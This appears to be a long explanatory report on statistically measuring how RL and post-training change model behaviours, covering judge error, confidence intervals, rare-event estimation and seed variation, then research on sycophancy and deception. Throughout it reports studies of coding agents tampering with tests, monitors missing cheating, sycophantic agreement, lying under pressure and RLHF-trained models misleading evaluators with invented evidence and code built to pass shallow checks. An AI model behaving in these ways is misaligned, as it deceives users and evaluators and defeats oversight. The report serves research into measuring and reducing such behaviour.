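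An alternative called PPI++ averages the human labels for one model, then refines that average using the judge's labels on the remaining responses. It requires separate human labels for each model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds it more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated its size at about 14 points, so no method fully corrected for a bad judge. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model's responses and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

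### How precise is a ratio of 15?

Even with perfect labels, a second batch of 2,000 responses would give somewhat different counts. The usual confidence interval for a ratio works with its natural logarithm. The standard error of this logarithm, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(1/4 − 1/2000 + 1/60 − 1/2000) ≈ 0.515

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from the logarithm gives a factor of 2.75, so the 95% interval runs from 15/2.75 to 15 × 2.75, or about 5.5 to 41. These counts are strong evidence that tampering became more common, but the rise could be anywhere from about sixfold to about fortyfold. The rate difference is known more precisely, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The ratio for sycophancy, which rose from 600 responses to 900, is also more precise, with an interval of 1.4 to 1.6.

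Nearly all the uncertainty in the tampering ratio comes from the 4 cases before RL, because 1/4 is much larger than 1/60. Most additional samples should therefore come from the starting model. If researchers draw 18,000 more responses from it and find 40 cases in the total of 20,000, the interval narrows to about 10 to 22. Drawing the extra 18,000 from the RL model instead would leave the interval at about 5.6 to 40.

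The starting model's true rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no cases. If the true rate is p₀, the chance of seeing no cases in 2,000 responses is (1 − p₀)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p₀ is about 0.15%. Zero cases in 2,000 responses therefore rule out rates above about 0.15% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of responses gives approximately the same limit.) If the RL model tampers in 3% of responses, its rate is probably at least about 20 times the starting model's, and the data put no upper limit on that ratio.

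Adding a pseudocount to every count, such as the ½ that Enrich2 uses, avoids division by zero. With 4 and 60 cases, adding ½ only changes the ratio from 15 to 13.4. With 0 and 60, adding ½ gives a ratio of 121 and adding 1 gives 61, so the result depends heavily on the constant. Pseudocounts also distort rankings. With ½ added, a behavior that goes from 0 cases to 3 gets a ratio of 7 and ranks far above sycophancy, although chance alone often produces a difference that small. A lower bound, like the "at least 20" above, better reflects what the data support.

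### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The intervals so far assume 2,000 independent responses. Studies often use fewer prompts and sample each one several times, and responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If a prompt tempts the model to tamper once, it will probably do so again. Suppose there are 100 prompts with 20 responses each, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.3. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent responses by a factor of

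1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 2,000 responses carry as much information as about 300 independent ones (2,000/6.7). If this applies to both models, the interval for the tampering ratio widens from 5.5–41 to roughly 1.1–200. With 400 prompts and 5 responses each, the same number of responses would carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. Collecting responses to new prompts is therefore almost always more informative than collecting more responses to old ones.

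Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this kind of dependence. In Miller's data, the dependence came from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A simpler method is to resample whole prompts, with all their responses, thousands of times and measure how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs such calculations on the output of common evaluation tools.

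Both models usually answer the same prompts, and a paired analysis makes use of this. It calculates the change for each prompt and then measures how much those changes vary. A prompt that invites flattery probably does so before and after RL, so its general tendency cancels out. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · SE₁ · SE₂ · correlation)

where the correlation measures how closely the two models' scores agree from prompt to prompt. In the sycophancy example, with 100 prompts and 20 responses each, an unpaired analysis gives a rise of 15 points, plus or minus 7.7. If the correlation is 0.8, the paired analysis gives 15 points, plus or minus 3.5, from the same data. Pairing helps less with rare behaviors, since most prompts then have no cases from either model.

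Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise give a flattering one-word answer 45% of the time never gives it, and one that would otherwise give it 55% of the time always does. A small change in tendency can then look like a change from 0% to 100%.

### Estimating very rare behaviors

Ordinary sampling works poorly when a behavior's probability is below about one divided by the number of responses sampled. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the count is then almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Such behaviors still occur in a widely used model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 313 harmful requests. When only its most likely answer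 to each request was considered, the model complied with 0.3% of them. With 10,000 samples per request, it complied at least once with 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these rates with fewer samples. They build a "proposal" model by adjusting the original model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They sample from the proposal and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal tampers in 100 of 500 responses, and each of those is 100 times as likely under the proposal as under the original. Each case counts as 0.01, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.01/500, or 0.2%. In their tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, and the method generally matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It worked for both sycophancy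 and harmful requests.

Goodfire's amplification lacks this weighting step, so it can't estimate rates. For an enrichment study, the RL checkpoint is a natural proposal model because it already produces the behavior often, and weighting its responses would give an estimate of how often the starting model produces it. As with the Price equation's weights, though, a few responses may dominate the estimate if the two models assign very different probabilities to the same responses.

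Importance sampling can produce an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Suppose the starting model tampers both by rewriting the test file and by changing the numbers in the problem, but the proposal almost always does the first. A sample may then contain no cases of the second, so the estimate misses them. When such a case does appear, its weight is very large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and looks for proposals that make every route to the behavior more likely by a similar factor.

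Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a proposal model. They pause at intervals and shift the remaining budget towards unfinished responses that seem likely to show the behavior, based on the model's internal activity. They then weight the responses to correct for this oversampling.

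Rare behaviors can also depend on rare prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of the behavior for each of several hundred prompts and extrapolate from the ten highest. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, and they extend this line to forecast the risk for larger numbers of prompts. In 86% of their misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, and forecasts with tenfold errors are too imprecise to detect a threefold enrichment.

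*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. If a search for prompts that trigger a behavior succeeds on the RL model and fails on the starting model, the difference may be due only to chance, or to a search method that works better on one of the models.

### One training run is one draw

All these intervals describe two particular checkpoints. A claim about the reward's effect also covers training runs that nobody has carried out, and these could turn out differently because chance in early sampling affects what training reinforces.

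Suppose researchers repeat the same RL on coding tasks ten times, changing only the random seed, and seven runs produce a model that cheats but three don't. A study with only one of these runs would have had a three in ten chance of concluding that this training doesn't cause cheating. Even with ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share that end in cheating is wide, at about 40% to 89%. When results are this divided, it is better to report each run, because the average cheating rate describes none of them.

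Khursheed and colleagues saw two runs of the same training diverge sharply in a behavior the reward didn't target. They first trained a model to prefer certain cheeses, then trained it with RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. After one run, the model still chose the preferred cheese on 359 of 360 questions, but after the other it did so only 46.4% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning results can also vary a good deal between runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as insecure code makes a model misbehave more broadly. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between identical training runs by about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition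 Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) repeated three fine-tuning runs with new seeds and got results that agreed within their intervals. One model's score for declining extra power and resources fell by 12.1 points in the first run and 12.4 in the second. Random differences early in training have more chance to compound in RL, because RL trains on what the model writes, while supervised fine-tuning uses the same text each time.

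Some apparent variation between seeds is sampling noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined difficulty labels for RLVR prompts, based on 32 responses per prompt. The labels differed between independently trained models, but testing one fixed model twice reproduced about 81% of that disagreement. Researchers should therefore measure each checkpoint twice before attributing a difference to the seed.

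Sampling more responses from each run doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by having few runs. Suppose three RL runs end with tampering rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. A million responses from each would estimate those three rates almost exactly, but the 95% interval for the average over all possible runs would still extend from zero to about 13%. Several runs are too expensive for many studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and acknowledges that its intervals leave out most of the variation between runs. A one-run study can still show that a particular checkpoint tampers fifteen times as often as the model it came from, but it provides much weaker evidence that another run with the same reward would have a similar effect.

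### Checking many behaviors at once

A profile of 40 behaviors at five checkpoints involves 200 comparisons. If RL changed nothing and the researchers tested each comparison at the usual 5% level, about 10 would be significant by chance.

These false findings can look convincing because all five checkpoints are compared with the same sample from the starting model. If the starting model happens to tamper in 1 response in that sample instead of the expected 4, every later checkpoint will seem enriched, which will look like a steady trend. A second sample from the starting model would expose the error.

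The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.025%. This guards well against false findings but misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a broad search with follow-up checks. Both procedures rely on accurate standard errors. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors are half their proper size, a test at the "5%" level raises a false alarm about a third of the time.

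Comparing a model with itself reveals confidence intervals that are too narrow. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice on a set of questions about self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 13, the intervals would have been far too narrow.

Picking the behavior with the largest measured change also exaggerates that change, because random error usually made it larger. Suppose 50 behaviors each have a true rate of 1% before and after RL, and researchers draw 2,000 responses from each model. The largest of the 50 ratios of after-RL rate to before-RL rate will typically be about 2, even though no true rate changed. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dimensions of behavior, harmful fine-tuning lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Kaplan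 chose this dimension for closer study partly because of that result and wrote new questions for it, on which the score fell by 12 points.

Fresh data are the best remedy. Researchers can search for changed behaviors on one set of prompts and measure them on another, as Kempf and colleagues did. Similarly, if they pick the checkpoint where tampering peaked, they need new responses from it to estimate how high the peak was.

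### When pooling prompts reverses the result

A total can rise while the rate falls in every group of prompts. Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones before RL, and the same tasks afterwards. The researchers count tampering only in runs where the agent reached the test files:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Hard tasks | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
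| All tasks | 36 of 900 (4%) | 88 of 1,600 (5.5%) |

The tampering rate halved on both easy and hard tasks, but the pooled rate rose because RL made the agent much better at reaching the tests on hard tasks, where tampering is more common. When easy and hard tasks are given equal weight for both models, the rate falls from 11% before RL to 5.5% after. Users still receive more tampered code, with 88 cases instead of 36, but the pooled rise isn't evidence that the agent became more inclined to tamper.

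This reversal can't happen if both models answer the same prompts the same number of times and researchers count every response. It can happen when researchers divide by the number of opportunities, or when they discard cut-off or unreadable responses and lose more from one model than from the other. Kaplan reports unanswered questions separately for this reason.

Khursheed and colleagues tested monitors, which are language models that read a coding agent's work and flag cheating. On one benchmark, the monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models trained to follow a written constitution than of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b. This difference largely disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model cheated. It had arisen mostly because the constitution-trained models cheated more on tasks where cheating is hard to spot.

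Pooling can also hide a change. The average over Kaplan's seven dimensions barely moved in the preliminary run, even though self-interest shifted clearly.

### When a study finds no change

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. With 2,000 independent responses from each model, researchers can reliably detect a rise in tampering from 0.2% only if the rate increases about four- or fivefold, and they would usually miss a true doubling. Researchers who report "no change" therefore need to state the smallest change their study would probably have detected. Kaplan sets this at 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size. In Kaplan's study, it was about 3 points for the most precise comparisons, but between 11 and 23 points on a set of only 35 harmful requests.

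Even a precise null result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its self-interest score was within about a point of the score after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. A before-and-after study that tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have missed almost all of the change.

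### What a trustworthy report states

Besides the counts, rates and ratio, readers need enough information to judge which of these errors could explain the result:

- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model's responses, how many responses people checked, and whether they worked blind
- whether the rates are raw or corrected, and by what method
- the number of different prompts as well as the number of responses, and how many responses the researchers discarded from each model
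- what the confidence interval covers: the choice of prompts, the sampling of responses, the judge's errors, the training seed, or only some of these
- the number of RL runs, with the result of each
- how many behaviors and checkpoints the researchers examined, and whether they chose the reported ones before or after seeing the data
- results for each group of prompts as well as the total
- for any claim of no change, the smallest change the study could have detected

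For the tampering example, such a report might say that one RL run raised the rate from 4 to 60 per 2,000 responses, with one response per prompt, and that people confirmed every flagged case without knowing which model wrote it. It might also say that the ratio of 15 has a 95% interval of 5.5 to 41, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

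## Sycophancy before and after training

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement alone isn't enough to show sycophancy, because the user may be right.

Some cases remain hard to classify, and the common tests treat them differently. If a nurse says that a dosage figure looks wrong, a model with only 60% confidence in the figure has good reason to reconsider, because the nurse may know better. Praise for a good poem is accurate, even if it also pleases the poet. The response "clear layout, but the second step divides by zero" is tactful but still corrects the user.

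| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Treatment of the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Choosing the answer that matches the user's stated view | Counts any match, reasonable or not |
| Suggested answer | Switching to a wrong answer that the user proposed | Counts deference to a user who might know better |
| "Are you sure?" | Dropping a correct answer after the user objects | Counts the same deference |
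| Feedback | Commenting more favorably on a text the user likes or wrote | Leaves out deserved praise but counts tact |

The feedback test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's comments on the same text with and without a remark such as "I wrote this". Because the text doesn't change, deserved praise doesn't affect the score. But the judge decides only which comment is more positive, so gentler wording raises the score even if every criticism is still there.

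The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is better at distinguishing tact from sycophancy. It first labels whether the user's claim is valid, then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A soft challenge to a false claim does not count as sycophantic. The grader agreed with the majority of human labelers on 275 of 299 examples.

### The dispute over base models

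In an early comparison of models before and after RLHF, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write questions in which a user describes themselves, states or implies an opinion, and asks an assistant to choose an answer. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. The result was surprising because nothing in the prompt indicated to a base model that this particular assistant was agreeable.

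In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is chance, and larger base models agreed no more than smaller ones. The later instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 clearly agreed with users.

A difference in scoring could in principle produce both results. Perez's team measured the share of questions on which the user's answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged the probability of the user's answer across questions. If a base model gives the user's answer a probability of 55% on every question, it scores 100% by the first method and 55% by the second. When nostalgebraist switched to the Perez team's method, the results hardly changed.

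Perez's prompts also had the assistant begin "I believe the best answer is", while nostalgebraist's did not. Adding the phrase raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Both changes are far too small to explain the gap.

The remaining explanation is that the models themselves differ, since they learned from different text. Yao and colleagues cite a third result, in which base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters were sycophantic and instruction tuning made them more so. The best-supported reading is that families of base models differ in how much they agree with a stated opinion. The results from OpenAI's models are good evidence that pretraining at scale doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy, but they can't show that base models in general lack it.

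*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found one model family that behaves unlike the rest. The paper compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. It counted a "flip" when a model answered a question correctly without the cue but gave the wrong answer favored by the cue when it was present. Llama 3.1 had 11 flips as a base model and about 5,950 after instruction tuning. For Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, the base model had between 1% and 4% as many flips as the instruction-tuned version.

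In Qwen2.5, by contrast, flips fell from 5,580 in the base model to about 3,680 after tuning. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason, though their comparison can't test it. The figures are also counts, not rates, so a base model that got fewer of the neutral questions right had fewer correct answers that could flip.

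### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviors as one. They tested 13 open checkpoints from five lineages, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In some runs the user's claim came with the question, and in others the user objected after the model had answered.

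For claims that came with the question, they separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it. The "gap" is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The "push" is how much the claim shrinks the gap. Suppose that without the claim, a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, while the post-trained model gives them 95% and 1%. The gaps are 1.1 and 4.6. A push of 2 makes the base model switch, but the post-trained model keeps its answer, even though the claim influenced both equally.

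Post-training widened the gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20, so in this setting a lower rate of switching partly reflects a firmer first choice. Every base model already shifted toward the suggested answer, and the base models gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's claim moved them more than that of a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Ten such comparisons had the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the shift isn't deference, however, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

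Models gave in to objections mostly after post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their correct answers. The post-trained models dropped more than half of the answers they had been least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most confident in. When the user replied with a sentence naming an alternative answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence was included with the question.

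The stages that made models give in more often differed between lineages. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at SFT, at DPO and again in the final model, after RL. These measurements were based only on the letter the model chose, so a model that reasons before answering might behave differently. Other researchers also found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers under a bare challenge.

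This distinction explains why tests of stated claims and tests of objections give different results for base models. It doesn't settle the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, because both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt.

### What human preferences reward

If people prefer responses that agree with them, a reward model that learns from their choices will favor agreement too. Sharma and colleagues tested whether people have this preference, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression used these features to predict which response people had chosen. It was 71.3% accurate on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

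Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted whether a response was chosen. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether the preference for agreement persists when the user is wrong. They graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

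Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. "Human feedback" is too broad a label for the cause, because the reward depends on who compares the responses and what they are asked to judge. Even a dataset that rewards agreement only when the user is right might teach a model to agree when the user is wrong.

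### The same reward, in two directions

Sharma and colleagues then tracked sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with RL against such a reward, a preference model trained on both human and AI judgments. Feedback sycophancy rose, as did "mimicry", in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They reported no such rise in answer sycophancy, the loss of accuracy when a user suggests an answer.

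The researchers also used the same preference model for best-of-n selection, choosing from up to 32 responses per prompt written by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. Answer sycophancy and mimicry both fell as n increased, whereas mimicry rose under RL. The reason for this difference can't be determined from the comparison, because the starting models and training prompts differed and RL can carry a habit over from one prompt to another.

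The reward still favored sycophancy more than necessary. When a request for truthful answers was placed before the dialogue that the preference model scored, selection produced less sycophantic responses. In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the original preference model preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

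Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its RL began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that RL did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the preference model had strongly penalized it.

### When a preference reward increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which a reward pushes the rate up or down. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the starting model's responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the rate of agreement changes by

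p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is the same average over all responses. Sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The change in percentage points is small if the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does.

When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards. When it is weak, a few very high-scoring responses can decide the outcome. Suppose half the responses agree with the user and each receives a reward of 1. The other half are corrections, of which 90% receive 0 and the remaining 10%, which are excellent, receive 3. The average reward for a correction is 0.3, so with β = 2 the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 55%. With β = 0.5, the excellent corrections get much more weight, and the rate falls to 15%.

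The paper also works backwards from the reward to the preference data. It takes pairs of responses, one agreeing and one correcting, and averages the log odds that people prefer the agreeing one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their reward scores. If preferences fit this model, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log odds are positive.

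Even if people prefer agreement in most comparisons, it may not get the higher reward on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they each win only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so correction gets the higher reward on average.

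To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each factual prompt in a set and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, but this comparison covered only one pair of checkpoints.

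The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two groups of responses by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the difference in reward may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The result could still plausibly explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed findings. If the same reward favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others, training can increase sycophancy on some tests and reduce it on others.

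Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the rate from rising, which is β · log(m₁/m₀). In the example with β = 2, the penalty is about 0.4. They did not train a model with this penalty.

### Sycophancy from data that looks neutral

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data contains no sycophantic conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer under pressure, using 1,000 questions and 11 challenges. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through RLVR.

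Only 4% of the examples in the DPO dataset have more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found no overt sycophantic agreement among them. The rest are single exchanges, with no objection for a model to give in to. But in nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO trains a model to respond more like the writer of the preferred responses and less like the writer of the rejected ones.

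Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the two writers matters. The official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came from a mixture of writers, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

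An AI grader's instructions can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophancy. A language model wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite. The rubric emphasizing social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request for rubrics had not mentioned sycophancy.

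The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of the 40 rubrics and tested every model on about 3,300 prompts. Models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The gap between emphasized and opposite values grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at the end of training. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in a million. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so the result applies to rubrics that reward agreement and not to value-based grading in general.

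### Consistency training

Some post-training methods use no human preferences or correct answers. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. In one version, the model writes three answers, keeps the one it assigns the highest probability, and trains on it.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, then tested them with wrong answers. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, but the same methods usually reduced reward hacking.

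Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, while the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects against this effect, but the two versions differ by all of Llama's post-training, so the comparison can't isolate RLHF's contribution. All the models were also sycophantic before consistency training. In an ordinary model that usually corrects its users, the same kind of training could reinforce the corrections.

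Training the models on one of their own answers per prompt, without scoring or selection, lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the selection step caused much of the increase. Consistency training isn't RL, but best-of-n and RL also select among a model's own answers, and when most of those answers already agree with the user, that agreement is easy to reinforce.

### Direction, size and dependence on the reward

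Post-training as a whole usually makes models more likely to give in when a user objects, but RL doesn't consistently increase or decrease sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy rose during Claude 2's RL, and OLMo 2 gave in more often after its final RL stage. Olmo 3 hardly changed during RL, with an enrichment ratio of about 1, compared with about 2.7 across DPO.

The size of the effect depends on how much training rewards agreement. In the rubric experiment, where the two runs in each pair differed only in the reward, the ratio between their average rates was just 1.08. By contrast, the small model that Soubki and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion, because copying suggestions had been a good way to earn reward. Large changes can also reach users, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

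Before training, developers can check whether the reward favors sycophancy by scoring agreeing and correcting responses of matched length and tone to the same prompts. If agreeing responses score higher on prompts where the user is wrong, RL will probably make the model more sycophantic on those prompts, even if the reward favors correction on average.

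## Deception and misleading answers before and after training

A sycophantic model misleads users by agreeing with them, but a model can also mislead users who have expressed no view. Researchers use "deception" to mean several different things, and whether deception rises or falls during RL can depend on which one they measure.

### Four meanings of deception

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on Sundays, and an assistant replies, "I checked the museum's website, and it opens at 10." The museum opens at 11, and the assistant has no web access. When researchers ask the assistant the same question in neutral terms, it again says 10.

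| Meaning of deception | What a labeler compares | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The claims and the facts | Deceptive, because both claims are false |
| Contradicted statement | The claims and what the model says or does elsewhere | The opening time is an honest mistake, but the website visit is a lie |
| Persuasive wrong answer | The answer, the facts and an evaluator's verdict | Deceptive if the evaluator accepts it |
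| Indifference to truth | Many claims and the model's beliefs about them | Impossible to label from one answer |

Counting false statements requires only an answer key, but the count includes honest mistakes, which become rarer as a model becomes more capable. To count statements that contradict what the model believed or did, researchers need evidence of that belief or action. In MASK, a test that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. The model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief.

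How persuasive a model is depends partly on the evaluator, because someone with an hour to check an answer will accept fewer errors than someone with three minutes. A model is indifferent to truth if its claims don't depend on its beliefs, and detecting this requires a large set of answers.

These measures can move in different directions during the same training run. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after RL:

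| | Before RL | After RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| False answers that contradict the model's own belief | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| False answers that evaluators accept | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Share of false answers that evaluators accept | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |

After RL, the model makes half as many errors but tells more lies. Each false answer is more likely to convince evaluators, but they accept fewer false answers in total because the model gives fewer.

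Evidence about a model's beliefs can also mislead researchers. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The model reasoned that its rules did not apply before giving 92% of its harmful answers, for example because a crime was not violent. A copy with the same RL but no constitution did so before 34% of its harmful answers. If a model convinced itself of a false factual claim in this way, the claim would agree with its reasoning, and a test for contradictions between the two would miss the deception.

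### When the reward is human approval

The best-known studies of deception and RLHF, from 2024 and 2025, used models that are small by current standards. They tested whether a model rewarded for approval learns to gain it with wrong answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs before and after RLHF. They gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, then checked the verdicts against the right answers. RLHF made evaluators more likely to approve the models' answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task.

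The wrong answers had become harder to recognize. On the reading task, the trained model supported them with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try, and its code was harder to read.

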